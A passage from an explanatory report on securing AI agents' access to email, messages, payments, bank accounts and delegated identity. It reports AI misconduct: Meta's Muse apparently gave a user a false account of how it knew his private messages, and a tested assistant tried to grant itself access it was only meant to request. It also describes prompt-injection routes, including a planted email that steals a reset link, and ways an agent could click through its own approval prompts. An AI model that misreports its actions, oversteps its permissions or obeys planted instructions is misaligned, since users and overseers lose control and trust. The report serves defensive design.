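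Multi-CaMeL prevents this by making agents send instructions and data separately. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool's output, and data keeps its labels when it passes to another agent. In the AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past individual protection exploited the handover between agents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) finds more generally that separate defences rarely combine to make a system secure.

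An organisation can look for dangerous combinations before its agents run. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a static analysis, which examines permissions without observing the agents at work. It draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read, or if the two can communicate directly. This resembles the count of routes between services, except that the data travels through agents.

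Parisel keeps only the links that could have a wide effect. The method arranges the organisation as a tree, with the whole company at the top and departments below it. The distance between two resources is F / 2^(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both (0 for the whole company) and F ranges from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive the resources are. For two agents linked through a shared resource, Parisel takes the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read, and keeps the link if this distance reaches a threshold the organisation sets.

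Suppose a support agent reads customers' emails and writes support tickets. A finance agent reads those tickets and the company's ledger and can issue refunds. The tickets and the ledger belong to different departments, so D is 0, and if F is 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this link. The support agent can't issue refunds, but a customer's email could influence what it writes in a ticket and therefore what the finance agent does.

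If the finance agent could read only records in the support department, D would be 1 and the distance would be about 0.22, so the same threshold would exclude the link. That could be a mistake, because the finance agent could still issue refunds. Parisel acknowledges that distance doesn't measure the severity of an action. The analysis also shows only what might happen under the current permissions. Parisel illustrates it with an example instead of testing it on a working organisation.

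An organisation can forbid combinations of access that it has identified as dangerous. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes deriving these prohibitions from company policy and using them alongside limits based on an agent's role and task. For example, an HR agent might be allowed to read salary records for one task and email outsiders for another, but never to do both in the same task. Companies already apply a similar principle when they bar employees from approving payments they requested.

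Noyan's design can also run in an observation mode, which records but doesn't block permission requests that don't fit the task. A company could use those records to see which legitimate jobs a ban would disrupt. But a ban that applies to each agent separately is easy to defeat by accident. If one agent can read salary records and save them in a shared folder, and another can read that folder and email outsiders, neither agent breaks the ban, but the salary records can still leave the company.

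## User consent and approval for email, messages and calendars

An agent that can read a user's inbox could get into accounts the user never connected to it, so a list of connected services understates what the agent can reach. Most online accounts let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, and whoever opens the link can choose the new password. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, made this point in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, calling email access "the keys to your digital life". His company benefits from such warnings, but the reset process is easy to verify.

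Suppose an attacker asks a shop to reset the user's password, then emails the agent an instruction to forward the shop's latest message. If the agent can read and send email and obeys, the attacker gets the reset link and can take over the account. Withholding permission to send email only partly prevents this, because the agent could pass the link on through a web form or another connected service. One-time login codes that arrive by text or email carry the same risk until they expire. The dinner assistant needs none of these messages, so software between it and the mailbox could hide them if it recognised them reliably.

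Sending a message is also hard to reverse. Some email services hold a message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it, but after that the recipient may read, copy or act on it.

Scheduling usually requires much less access, since a free/busy permission is enough to find an evening for the dinner. If the assistant adds an event on the wrong day, the user can delete it. Inviting guests is riskier, because calendar services usually email each guest an invitation, so an assistant should treat it as sending a message.

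### People who never agreed

In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's text conversations, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. The user must install it and grant several system permissions, but the other people in the conversations have no say, as Sataua points out in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (2026).

OpenAI says the plugin reads messages only when a request calls for them and does not build an index of the user's history. ChatGPT's desktop app stores conversations on the Mac by default. But if the user chooses to store a conversation in the cloud, any messages in it also go to OpenAI's servers, including texts from friends who can't see that setting. ChatGPT may use those messages in its saved memories.

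Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, told Sataua that the plugin could work like spyware for people who depend on private communication. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, found the word "a little too strong", because spyware usually works without the user's permission and this feature is off until the user enables it. But he agreed that granting access gives up many of the benefits of end-to-end encryption. Richardson's distinction holds for the Mac's owner, but Walsh was mainly concerned about the people who write to that owner, who aren't notified that an agent can read what they send. Restricting the agent to one conversation for one request would expose far fewer of them, though they still wouldn't have a choice.

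### The dispute over Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) describes an agent that asks for the user's email, calendar, smart home accounts and payment card, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Users could choose whether Muse could only read their email or also send messages, and they could disconnect a service at any time, according to Fast Company Middle East. The National reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said users controlled "what it can access".

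On a Mac, Muse could also connect to Apple's Messages app, but only with a permission called Full Disk Access. Shivam explains in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (2026) that this permission gives an app access to all the files on the computer, including data from Mail, Messages and the Safari browser. Apple cites backup software as a reason for having it. An app can't grant itself the permission, so the user has to turn it on in System Settings.

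The Full Disk Access permission is far broader than most uses of it require. For example, macos-messages, a command-line tool that reads messages, requires it for the entire terminal app the tool runs in, so other commands the user runs in that terminal can use the same access.

Jason Aten, a technology columnist for *Inc.*, installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini he used to test agents. On 19 September, Muse sent him a notification with an idea for a column. The idea came from his private conversation in Messages with his podcast co-host, and Muse also mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. Aten wrote that he remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to his messages and calendar, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

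When Aten asked Muse how it knew about the conversation, it replied that it had seen only notifications. He then found that the app's sync had reached row 187,462 of his Messages database. He did not know how many messages that represented, but he thought it was far more than notifications could explain.

TechRadar's *Apple will start limiting Mac disk access for developers* reported that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said on 30 September that Muse could read messages only if the user turned on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector within Muse, and that both were "entirely opt-in". David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs acknowledged that Muse had given Aten a false explanation, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*. He did not concede that the access was unauthorised.

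Aten and Meta still disagree about whether he gave permission. *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Aten said he had not granted Full Disk Access. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, reads a later column as suggesting that Aten turned the permission on and then off again, although Aten did not say so explicitly. Aten also said he had declined the Messages connector during setup but later found it enabled. That would be a fault in Muse itself, regardless of the Mac's permissions.

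Other developers tried to work out what had happened. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own Mac app to read the Messages database, but macOS blocked the attempt. He then tried to reach the database by controlling Terminal, another app that could have had access, and macOS showed a confirmation request, which he thought Aten would have noticed. Jeff Johnson also tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

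Their work makes it unlikely that Muse secretly bypassed the Mac's protection. Aten may have granted the permission and forgotten, or Muse may have kept its access after he withdrew it. *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple* describes an earlier case in which apps could still read a user's Mail folder after the user withdrew Full Disk Access. Apple closed that report without identifying a security issue.

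Aten also said that Muse did not appear in the Mac's list of apps for Full Disk Access, which is difficult to reconcile with either side's account. An app with the permission should be on that list, and IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains that an app could also appear there, switched off, after macOS had refused it access to a protected file. Nobody can say which account is right without an independent examination of the Mac.

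### Apple's response

On 2 October, Apple announced that users would be able to grant Full Disk Access only "with very explicit user action" (quoted in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*). Apple said some developers were using the permission to expose users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this, and that it could also harm the privacy of people those users communicated with. The statement did not mention Meta or Muse.

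Gruber suggests that many people misjudge the risk because of their experience with iPhones. An iPhone user can grant every permission an app requests without exposing their email or iMessages, because Apple doesn't offer outside apps permission to access them. A Mac user who does the same can give the app access to nearly everything on the disk.

But Gruber worried that the change would harm legitimate tools. He uses several apps that need Full Disk Access and would be much less useful if he had to authorise them each time. Heer has granted this access to disk utilities, Terminal and the design app Sketch, and objected to Apple's description of it as a permission for backup apps. Heer also expected Apple to exempt its own assistant, Siri, which would make it harder for other agents to compete.

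Apple included the new controls in a test version of macOS 27.3 in November. The approval screen now lists what an app with Full Disk Access could do, including "Read, Change, Delete and Export all your Data", according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. The screen also encourages users to share only specific folders. Apple also split a separate permission for controlling other apps, so a user could let an agent work in Mail but not in Messages, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*.

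The developers' fears have proved partly justified. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that backup and assistive apps can apply to keep their previous behaviour on new installations, but tools such as Sketch cannot. Other developers have to make their apps work with access to only some folders or apps. Users who dislike the new warnings can turn them off with Terminal commands, but they lose some of the new controls, according to *macOS 27.3*, an article on the German site ifun.de.

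Existing permissions also stay in force, so someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September and forgot about it would get no protection from the new screen unless they reviewed their settings. The update was in its third beta when appgefahren published *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 ist da*, and IBTimes Australia expected a public release in December.

### What an approval gate should ask

Full Disk Access determines in advance what an app may reach, whereas an approval gate makes an agent stop until a person confirms a particular action. Muse has such gates. The model proposes an action, and a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

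Stopping the agent is most useful when an action is hard to undo, affects someone else or gives the agent more access. A developer could apply those tests to the dinner assistant as follows.

| Action | Ask the user? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check free and busy times | No | It reveals little and changes nothing |
| Draft an invitation | No | Nobody receives it yet |
| Send the invitation to the three guests | Yes | The user can't recall it |
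| Answer a guest's question about the time | No, if the user has allowed replies about the dinner | The recipient and subject stay the same |
| Write to a new address or attach a file | Yes | It could send private data to a stranger |
| Delete email or set up automatic forwarding | Yes | It could hide an attack or expose future messages |
| Open a password reset link | Block it | The dinner doesn't require it |

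A prompt that reads only "Allow the assistant to send email?" doesn't give the user enough information to decide. The prompt should show the recipient's full address, because an attacker can use a familiar display name. It should also show the complete text and any attachments, and explain the effect in plain words, such as "This will share your home address with the restaurant." For a forwarding rule, the explanation matters most, because the rule will also apply to messages that haven't arrived yet.

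Ordinary software should build the approval prompt from the action the agent is about to take. If the model wrote the description, a planted instruction could make it describe a harmful message as harmless. Even without an attacker, the description could be wrong, as Muse's explanation to Aten was. The approval should apply only to the version the user saw, so that the agent has to ask again if it changes the recipient or the text.

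Users have to decide how long an approval lasts. One-time approval suits an unusual action, such as sending a tax return to an accountant. "Always allow" saves effort on routine work, but a user who clicks it for one invitation may also be approving every future email the agent sends. A middle option is to allow messages to the invitation's three guests until Friday. Meta says Muse's permissions can be limited to a task, service, transaction or period of time, which would allow this kind of approval. Under macOS 27.3, users can require an app to ask each time it needs access.

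An approval step also fails if the agent can complete it without the user. An agent that operates the screen could click "Allow" itself if the system accepted simulated clicks, and an agent with access to the inbox could follow a confirmation link sent by email. Confirmation should therefore come through something the agent can't control, such as a protected system prompt or the user's fingerprint on another device. The settings that control approval need the same protection. Apple's Terminal commands for turning off warnings are convenient for expert users, but they would be a weakness if an agent with permission to run commands could use them too.

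### Whether people read what they approve

The main objection to approval prompts is that people stop reading them. Meta's executives told Axios that if users had to approve every small action, they could start approving requests reflexively, which would undermine safety. Meta therefore designed Muse to ask before taking more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised.

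Mac users have complained about repeated prompts for years. In *The Mac Is a Power Tool*, Gruber (2024) welcomed reminders about which apps had access to private data but found it "infuriating" to confirm permissions he had already granted. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) warns that someone who clicks through every consent dialog won't catch a malicious app. Some early testers of macOS 27.3 also disliked its new indicator, which shows when one app is controlling another, because they couldn't dismiss it. One said it was especially annoying for apps they had already approved.

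These complaints show that prompts irritate some people, but not how often people approve something harmful. A high approval rate wouldn't show that either. If 499 of every 500 requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 99.8% of all requests, and a user who approves everything without reading it will approve 100%. A better test would include some requests that people should refuse and measure how many they refuse.

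The number of requests still matters, because people have limited attention. Suppose someone reads the first 5 requests each day and approves the rest without looking. If an agent makes 40 requests in a day and one of them, at random, is harmful, the person has a 12.5% chance of reading it. If the developer removes 30 harmless requests, the chance rises to 50%. But if the developer mistakenly removes the harmful request, the agent will take that action without asking.

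Deciding which requests to remove is therefore a security decision. Fixed rules can handle some cases. For example, the dinner assistant could write to three approved addresses without asking, while software blocks attachments and limits the number of messages. An automated reviewer, like the one in Claude Code, could handle less predictable cases. But a reviewer that reads an attacker's text may be manipulated too, so the actions with the worst consequences should still require a person's approval.

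Critics are right that asking users to approve an agent's actions is a poor substitute for limiting its access. A clear approval request lets the user stop an email from going to the wrong address, but by then the agent has already read whatever it used to write the email. It is also too late to protect a friend whose messages the agent searched. Approval can still catch mistakes that access limits can't prevent, such as inviting the right guests for the wrong Friday. The user is often the only person who would notice such an error, and is more likely to notice it if the agent hasn't already asked for approval 20 times that day.

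## Spending limits and access to bank accounts

Asking for approval at the moment of payment works only if the user is there to answer. Suppose the restaurant is full on Friday, and the user wants the dinner assistant to take the first table for four that comes free and pay the deposit at once. The user could give the assistant a card number, but the assistant could then use the card anywhere, and so could anyone who stole the number.

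A payment token lets an AI agent pay without holding the user's card number. The user's wallet or bank keeps the number and issues a substitute, which the payment network matches to the real card. The issuer can restrict the token to one shop or one amount, so that a thief gains little by copying it. A token alone doesn't show that the user wanted the purchase, so a payment mandate can be added, which is a signed record of what the agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when.

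### A payment mandate, step by step

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, attaches two linked mandates to every purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (the company that supplies the means of payment) and the merchant's payment processor. It may also go to the card network.

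A user who is present signs both mandates after seeing the finished order, while a user who will be away signs "open" mandates, which set conditions for an order that doesn't exist yet. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back its understanding of what the user wants. Ordinary software, with no AI model involved, then shows a screen where the user consents and signs, for example with a fingerprint check. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so someone who copies them can't use them without the matching private key.

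When a table comes free, the restaurant sends the assistant a signed order for four people at 7:30 pm on Friday, with a $30 deposit. The assistant then signs "closed" mandates that contain a hash of the order, a short code calculated from its contents that would change if anyone altered the date or price.

The assistant sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and compares the payment with the user's conditions. If both checks pass, the provider releases a payment credential for this purchase. The assistant passes the credential to the restaurant with the checkout mandates. The restaurant confirms that the hash belongs to the order it issued and that the booking meets the user's conditions. Its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this order. Companies must run all these checks in ordinary code, even if they use AI models elsewhere.

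The assistant may reveal only the conditions each company needs to check. The restaurant can verify the day and the number of guests without learning that the user would have paid $40, which it might otherwise charge.

Finally, the restaurant and its payment processor return signed receipts. In a dispute, an investigator can recalculate the hash and match the receipts to the mandates. This establishes what the user signed, what the restaurant offered and what each company accepted. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep these records or who must refund the customer.

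The evidence also starts with the conditions the user signed, so it omits the conversation that produced them. If the user asked for a vegetarian menu and the assistant left that out of the mandate, the records would support the restaurant's side.

### The dinner deposit as a mandate

For the dinner, the user could sign the following conditions.

| Condition | What the user signs | An error it stops |
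|---|---|---|
| Payee | The chosen restaurant | A planted email redirects the money to an attacker |
| Booking | Four people on Friday, between 7 and 9 pm | The assistant books a table for two |
| Cap | $40 | The restaurant asks for $60 |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 pm | The assistant pays after the user has made other plans |
| Single use | One order | The assistant retries after an error and pays two deposits |

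The last condition depends partly on the agent. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. A faulty or hijacked agent might ignore that rule, so the credential provider should keep its own record of used mandates. A repeated payment for the same order is easier to catch because the hash is identical.

The assistant could meet every condition and still choose poorly. It could take a table at 9 pm when one at 7:30 was also free, or pay a $40 non-refundable deposit when the restaurant also offered a refundable one. A mandate for the deposit wouldn't necessarily have spared Jason Yeh his $200 cancellation fee, since a restaurant can still claim a fee under its booking terms even if it can't charge the fee to the token.

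The main benefit of a capped mandate is a known maximum loss. If the assistant fails completely, a $40 mandate exposes only $40, whereas a stored card number exposes the whole credit limit. The cap applies to each mandate separately, so ten open $40 mandates would put $400 at risk. A wallet should therefore also limit the total.

### The card networks and OpenAI's protocol

A restaurant can't accept AP2 mandates unless its software supports them. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, enables the mandates only if both the business and the agent's platform have adopted them. Many small restaurants will therefore need a different method for some time.

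Visa and Mastercard have developed their own tokens for agents. A token can tie a card to a particular agent and let the issuing bank see that software made the purchase. The tokens can also work with AP2, in which the credential provider may obtain one from the card network.

OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, less than two weeks after AP2. *Protocol Deep Dive* describes it as connecting an AI product directly to a merchant's checkout and to Stripe's payment system. The payment uses a Shared Payment Token, which Stripe can limit to one seller, an amount and an expiry time. The token would protect the dinner deposit in much the same way as AP2's payment mandate, but without AP2's separate signed record of what the user wanted to buy.

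The schemes aren't strictly alternatives. Eco, a payments company, classes AP2 and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as ways to authorise a purchase, and OpenAI and Stripe's protocol as a way to check out.

### Bank passwords and approved connections

An agent doesn't need access to the user's bank account to make a card purchase, but it does for jobs such as analysing spending, paying bills from a current account or moving savings to an account with a better rate. It can get access by signing in with the user's password or through a data connection the bank has approved.

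Like other screen automation, an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) adds that the agent leaves no separate record of its actions. A customer who also gives the agent login codes defeats the purpose of multi-factor authentication. Criminals are already running phishing campaigns with fake agents, so people who get used to giving software their passwords may become easier to rob.

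An approved connection typically works like the OAuth grant for the calendar, so the agent never handles the password. The bank issues the token to an intermediary such as Plaid, which passes the data to the agent's developer. The bank can cut off the connection without locking out the customer. At the largest US banks these connections are read-only for agents, so the dinner assistant could check that the account contained $40 but couldn't send it to the restaurant.

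Some AI companies also limit their tools to read-only access to financial data. Google introduced a read-only feature for analysing spending through Google Wallet, and Anthropic launched a similar tool in November, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Read-only access still exposes a person's salary, debts and purchases. ByteDance barred its Doubao phone assistant from financial apps altogether.

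### What the banks changed

Meta's launch of Muse in September appears to have prompted the banks to act. Many of the agents the banks found in customers' accounts in October seemed to have valid passwords, but The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) says that others may have entered without permission. Six large institutions responded in different ways over the next few weeks.

| Institution | Change | Treatment of outside agents |
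|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Refusal announced 13 October; new agreement in force from 1 January 2027 | They may not sign in with a customer's credentials |
| Charles Schwab | Policy described 16 October | Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money |
| Bank of America | Warning issued 27 October | It tells customers not to share login details with them |
| Citi | New section added to its agreement in November | It warns customers against them and may block them without notice |
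| Wells Fargo | New agreement in force from 24 November | Customers may use them at their own risk |
| PNC | New agreement in force from 19 December | They may not make transactions unless PNC specifically permits it |

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said AI agents tried to move client money 10 to 20 times a week, according to National Law Review. That is a small number for a large brokerage, but a single transfer can move a client's savings.

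Citi (2026) defines an AI agent as software that acts for a customer autonomously, semi-autonomously or "non-autonomous[ly]", which could include an ordinary script. If a customer gives an agent access, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, even actions that contradict the customer's instructions. If the agent leaks the password and a stranger uses it, Citi treats the stranger's actions as authorised too. Citi's own AI tools are exempt from these terms.

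Citi has publicly said it doesn't permit outside agents to log in or transact, but the new section of its agreement only cautions customers and assigns them the risk if they use one. A customer might read that section as permission, although another part of the agreement forbids sharing a password with any other person.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that the bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own. The bank has long had a similar rule for people. Under the May 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer was responsible for everything a delegate did, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". But a human delegate received a separate username and password, and the customer could restrict some users to viewing the account. Neither limit applies to an agent that uses the customer's own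 login.

JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* also requires agents on its websites to identify themselves by labeling their traffic and answering truthfully if asked whether they are human. Several products in the 2025 AI Agent Index would have trouble complying because they present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers.

Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that Chase changed its terms on 27 October so that customers who give an outside AI access to their accounts accept all the resulting risks and losses, even from actions they didn't intend. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* describes a less definite warning from Bank of America that customers may be responsible.

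### Who bears a loss

These terms don't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit from it.

The regulation limits what a customer can lose this way. Someone who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the theft owes at most $50, and the limit rises to $500 for a later report. If a statement shows an unauthorised transfer and the customer does not report it within 60 days of receiving the statement, the customer can be liable for further transfers after that period.

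The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, forbids agreements that waive these rights. It also requires the bank to prove that the customer authorised a disputed transfer. A bank therefore can't use a contract to define a thief's transfer as authorised. Citi disclaims any duty to investigate an agent's authority, but it still has to investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer. Citi's terms on agents that exceed their authority include an exception for applicable law.

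However, Regulation E has an exception that favours the banks. If a customer gives someone an "access device", such as a card or code, that person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person's authority has ended. Wells Fargo's definition of an access device includes a username and password. Under the regulation's official commentary, a customer who lends a relative a card and permits a $20 withdrawal is liable if the relative takes $200. For customers who share their passwords, the new bank terms may therefore change less than they appear to.

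This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent because Regulation E refers to a "person", meaning a human or an organisation. A bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, so the customer made the transfer, or that the customer gave the password to the company that runs the agent. The customer could reply that they allowed the company only to read balances, and that no person decided to move the money.

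It is even harder to decide whether a transfer was authorised when the agent has been hijacked. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the access device by fraud. But an attacker who plants an instruction in an email never obtains the password. The agent already has it and makes the transfer for the attacker, much as Tymshare's compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing file. According to National Law Review, US regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

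Suppose the dinner assistant has the user's debit card details and pays a $60 deposit, although the user told it to spend no more than $40. Regulation E would probably not help, because the user supplied the card details and benefits if the restaurant deducts the deposit from the bill. With a mandate, the credential provider should have refused the payment. If it let the payment through by mistake, the user would at least have a signed record of the limit.

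Credit cards come under a separate law, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Here too, liability depends on whether the user gave the agent authority. In one store-card agreement, Citibank holds customers liable for purchases by anyone they let use the account, even if the customer didn't intend to be responsible. Retailers are taking similar positions. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Target now treats purchases by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer.

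Wells Fargo customers who withdraw an agent's permission must keep proof and show it to the bank on request, and they remain liable until they notify the bank. The bank explained that it can't always see when customers grant or withdraw permission outside its systems. Regulation E also requires customers to notify the bank, but it doesn't make their protection depend on keeping such proof. According to Realtid, Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop and it carries on anyway.

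The customer might then have a better claim against the agent's developer than against the bank. Vogel notes that California law now prevents companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. The customer would still have to show that the developer was at fault, and might have to go without the money in the meantime.

### Whether the banks are also protecting their deposits

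Banks have a financial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has warned that agents could automatically move money from current accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3–5%. On a balance of $10,000, the customer would earn $330–500 a year instead of $10. Banks rely on these cheap deposits to fund loans, and by one estimate they could lose $47 billion a year.

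Banks also want to charge for access. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, adopted a rule that would have made banks share account data for free with companies their customers chose. Bank trade groups sued, and a court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule. The bureau is now reconsidering both the ban on fees and who can act as a customer's representative. If it allows fees, banks could earn money from approved connections while continuing to block agents that use passwords.

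The banks are also developing competing products. Schwab has launched an assistant called Charley, and customers have used Wells Fargo's AI tool more than a billion times. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told *Wired* that banks were locking out external agents while building their own.

Even a bank with no interest in keeping deposits would have good security reasons to refuse an agent it cannot distinguish from its customer. David Sacks, who defended customers' use of agents, accepted part of this argument. According to The Blaze, he called read-only access "a sensible interim step" and wanted more caution about agents that can move money with a user's password. He also pointed to American Express, whose authorised connection in Muse lets customers grant, limit and revoke access.

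Banks have a weaker security reason to refuse a connection that lets an agent pay one named company up to a fixed amount. The bank would know that an agent was acting, could enforce the limit and would have a record for disputes. Schwab is building controlled connections, but they will not let agents move money, and Chase has given no date for direct access by agents. If a bank had the technology to check small, capped payments and still refused them, it would find it harder to attribute the refusal to security alone.

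## Identity, delegation and revocation across systems

An agent that signs in with its user's password looks like the user to any service. If the agent cancels a booking, the service records the cancellation as the user's. The user also can't revoke only the agent's access, because changing the password may disconnect every other app and device that relied on the old one.

Companies create a similar problem when they let an agent use a shared administrator account. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops business AI products, gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant for permission to view a dashboard. If the assistant grants it through the administrator account, the log doesn't show who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it.

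Vuppala's team tested an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried within seconds to grant the access itself. An application can refuse such an attempt only if it can tell the agent from an administrator.

Microsoft warned in July 2026 that companies often don't decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, its user's or a mix of the two. Investigators may then know which tool an agent called but not who authorised the call. Microsoft advises giving each agent its own identity and a named human owner. Logs should record the agent, the user it acted for, its permissions, and what it did to which resource. If several agents share a password or key, nobody can tell their actions apart, and revoking access is slow and often incomplete.

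### Handing the booking to a second agent

A delegation chain is the sequence by which a person's authority passes to an agent, and then from that agent to other agents or tools. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how software can trade one token for another at each step. The standard allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the user, which recreates the problem of the borrowed login. It also allows delegation, in which the token identifies both the user and the agent acting for them.

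Suppose the user has an account with a booking service that the restaurant's agent also uses to take reservations. The user signs in and authorises the dinner assistant, which receives a token that identifies both the user and the assistant. The assistant contacts the restaurant's agent, which offers a table at 7:30 on Friday but needs permission to reserve it in the user's name.

The assistant sends the booking service its own token and one that identifies the restaurant's agent, and asks for a new token that permits a single reservation. The service checks both tokens and whether the restaurant's agent may act for this user. A "may_act" entry in the assistant's token can list who is eligible. The service should also confirm that the assistant isn't requesting more authority than it has. It then issues the new token, which the restaurant's agent uses to reserve the table. If that agent passes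 part of the job to a table-planning tool, the exchange happens again.

| Who holds the token | Whom they act for | Earlier actors on record | What the token permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner assistant | The user | None | Searching for tables, reading past bookings, making or cancelling one reservation |
| Restaurant's agent | The user | Dinner assistant | Making one reservation for four on Friday, between 7 and 9 pm |
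| Table-planning tool | The user | Restaurant's agent and dinner assistant | Reading the time and size of that reservation |

If the assistant had handed over its own token, the restaurant's agent could have seen where else the user eats, and the log would have recorded that agent's actions as the assistant's.

Token Exchange allows this narrowing but doesn't guarantee it, because the server that issues each token decides what that token permits. Under the standard, earlier actors are listed for information only, so a service needs its own rule to refuse requests that came through a particular agent. McGuinness (2026) writes in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the acting agent across token types. A restaurant and a booking service run by different companies might therefore record the delegation chain in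 incompatible ways.

### Proposals for agent identity

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking three tokens. An ID token identifies the user, as in a "sign in with Google" login. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both. This token can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where a service can check whether the user has revoked it.

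Describing an agent's limitations to the systems it uses could prevent errors that permissions alone would not. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent that can process only text uses a doctor's login to enter a telemedicine portal. It suggests a diagnosis without considering a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the portal had received a description of the limitation, it could have flagged the video for a person to review.

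South and colleagues also suggest a check for handovers between agents. The receiving agent would turn a request in ordinary language into exact permissions and return them for the user or the assistant to approve. For example, the restaurant's agent might reply that it will read the guests' dietary needs and make one reservation. Both agents would have a record of the approved permissions.

Such records might help in a legal dispute. Under agency law, a business can sometimes hold a person to a deal their human agent made without authority, if the agent appeared to have it. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how this rule applies to AI agents. A signed delegation would let the restaurant check the assistant's actual authority before accepting the booking.

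*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an identifier for each agent instance, meaning one user's running copy of an agent with its own memory and tools. Identity binding would then link that instance to a person or company that can answer for its actions, much as a registry links a car's number plate to a driver. An ordinary OAuth token works with only one service, so it can't connect what an agent did at a restaurant with what it did at a bank. It also can't connect sub-agents to the agent that created them.

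Chan and colleagues also propose letting auditors certify an agent's properties, such as whether it deletes sensitive information after use. But they warn that certificates can mislead. They cite research on TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

Parts of these proposals now exist inside companies. In May 2025, Microsoft released a preview of Entra Agent ID, which gives an agent an identity separate from its user's, and it expanded the preview that November. Microsoft planned to make access rules for those identities generally available in July and August 2026, according to its *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents*. These products help an employer manage its agents, but they don't give a personal assistant an identity that every restaurant will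 recognise.

Connections on the open internet are less secure. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. The survey also found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 tested servers that used OAuth.

### What "Delegation Without Trust" tested

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker fully controls a model's output, and examine whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. They consider four attacks:

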